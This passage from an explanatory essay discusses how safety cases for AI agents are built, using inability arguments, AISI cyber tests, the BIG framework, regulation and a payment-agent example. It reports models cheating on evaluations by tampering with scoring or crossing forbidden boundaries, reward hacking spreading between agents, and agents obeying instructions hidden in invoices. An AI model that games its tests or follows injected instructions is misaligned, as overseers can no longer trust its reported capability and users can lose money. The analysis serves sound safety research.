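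The simplest argument, called an inability argument, is that a model could not cause a particular harm even if someone asked it to. To argue that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, the developer describes the attack, chooses test tasks that an attacker would need to be able to do, and shows that the model fails them even with good tools and instructions. This argument doesn't work for vehicles, since any car moving at speed can kill someone.

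Inability arguments can quickly become outdated. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests in a simulated company network where the testers had not planted any weakness. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

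AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. But they mean OpenAI can't base a safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra on the model being unable to break into such a network. OpenAI has to argue that the safeguards work, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

The evidence of inability was limited even for the older model. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, then by the $3/n$ rule its failures show only that its success rate is below about 25%. A criminal who can try a hundred times could succeed even at a much lower rate.

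Cheating makes these tests harder to interpret. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found it in all its capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, counting the run as a success overstates the capability it has shown. But the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, so counting the run as a failure may understate what it can do. For an inability argument, testers should fix the flaw and run the test again.

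*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the way AI developers have adapted safety cases. One example is a published template for cyber inability, which uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why a system that fails those tests poses no risk. In Assurance 2.0, going from the test results to that claim would be a substitution step, and someone would have to defend its side claim.

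Feakins and colleagues also object that these safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to finish a model, test it for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe because they didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include earlier decisions, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

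The criticism is fair, but the comparison with engines is imperfect. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Choosing training data carefully can make a dangerous capability less likely, but the developer still has to test for it.

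### Putting the model back into a system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model doesn't cause harm by itself, because harm also depends on the surrounding software, the people who use it and what they are trying to do. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the approach joins four arguments into one safety case. The table applies these arguments to the payment agent.

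| Argument in BIG | What it covers for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Who loses if the agent pays the wrong person or delays a small supplier's invoice, and whether they accept that risk |
| System safety | The gate, the approval of orders, the weekly review and the bank's own limits |
| Purpose-specific model | A separate network trained to recognise fraudulent invoices, if the company uses one |
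| General-purpose model | How often the language model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, and the results of attempts to trick it |

The proof of the spending cap belongs in the second row. The system safety argument uses York's SACE guidance and the purpose-specific one uses AMLAS, so someone who has worked on a vehicle safety case will recognise much of the structure. The general-purpose argument relies on capability tests, independent audits and testers' attempts to make the model misbehave.

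The split also shows who can supply the evidence. The model's developer can test the language model but doesn't know how each customer will use it. The company that pays invoices knows its own gate and staff, but it can't inspect the model's training. Suppliers and car makers have the same problem when they divide a driving system between them. The problem is worse here because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may change the model in ways the customer can't control.

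Habli and colleagues trace safety cases back to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, well before Britain required them from chemical sites. Regulators set goals and left the methods to the people who knew the technology, which suits a field that changes as quickly as AI. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics' point that little robust evidence shows safety cases make regulation more effective.

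Lee and colleagues offer a more detailed toolkit, which sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and supplies templates for combining them. Its seven families of evidence include formal methods, tests, expert judgement and data from use. A proof can directly support a claim that sets a constraint, such as "The agent spends at most 500 euros a day", but a claim about a capability, such as "The model cannot break into a well-defended network", needs tests.

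Lee and colleagues also deal with tasks that have no agreed right answer. Their case study is a government system that evaluates bids for public contracts. Nobody can measure its error rate if experts disagree about which bid is best, so the developer may have to argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. This approach is reasonable, but it allows the system to be as flawed as the existing process, which may never have been assessed for safety.

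### What laws and company frameworks require

The main laws on general-purpose AI require risk management and reporting, but not formal proof. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice must also justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Such a justification is close to a safety case with a list of defeaters. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

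According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *2025 pilot risk report* argues that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excludes harm that people intend and lesser faults such as writing code that only passes the tests, so a company needs a different argument to establish whether its agent will pay the wrong invoice.

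OpenAI's framework starts with capability. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities separately, then covers the safeguards. The "High" and "Critical" thresholds work like a series of inability arguments, because the developer can argue that a model below a threshold doesn't need the corresponding safeguards.

Developers can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. That is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive inability argument, because unnecessary safeguards usually do much less harm than missing ones.

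These documents mostly concern catastrophic risks from the model itself. A company that deploys an agent to handle payments or patient records may also face industry-specific rules, but its own safety case has to cover everyday harm.

### Why a cheating rate is not an accident rate

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as with the deleted file. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times.

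GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences are large enough to matter when a company chooses a model, but a safety case can't use these figures as it would use crashes per million miles.

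Miles driven on the road include each situation about as often as the car meets it, whereas Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 chosen scenarios. If a model cheats in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average is 0.8%. A company whose work is half made up of that scenario will see its agent cheat in about 10% of tasks. For a company that never does that kind of work, the rate may be close to zero.

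The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's cybersecurity tasks. The difference between that figure and Gray Swan's may reflect differences in the tests as much as in the models.

How often an agent cheats can also change with what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

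The $3/n$ rule can give a badly misleading bound for agents that share their work, because one failure can make the next more likely. A developer who plans to deploy agents in teams should therefore test whole teams and count each team as one trial.

A run that involves cheating may also cause no harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as causing severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares can't be used to convert a cheating rate into a rate of harm. Anthropic's cases likewise show that Claude can take unintended actions on real websites, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks in which such an incident could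 have happened.

A company that runs a payment agent could measure something closer to harm per mile, such as money lost per 100,000 payments in normal use. It would soon have good data on small mistakes, but large losses would be too rare to measure, as fatal crashes are for car makers. The spending cap is most useful for those rare losses because it limits their size even if the company doesn't know how often the agent misbehaves.
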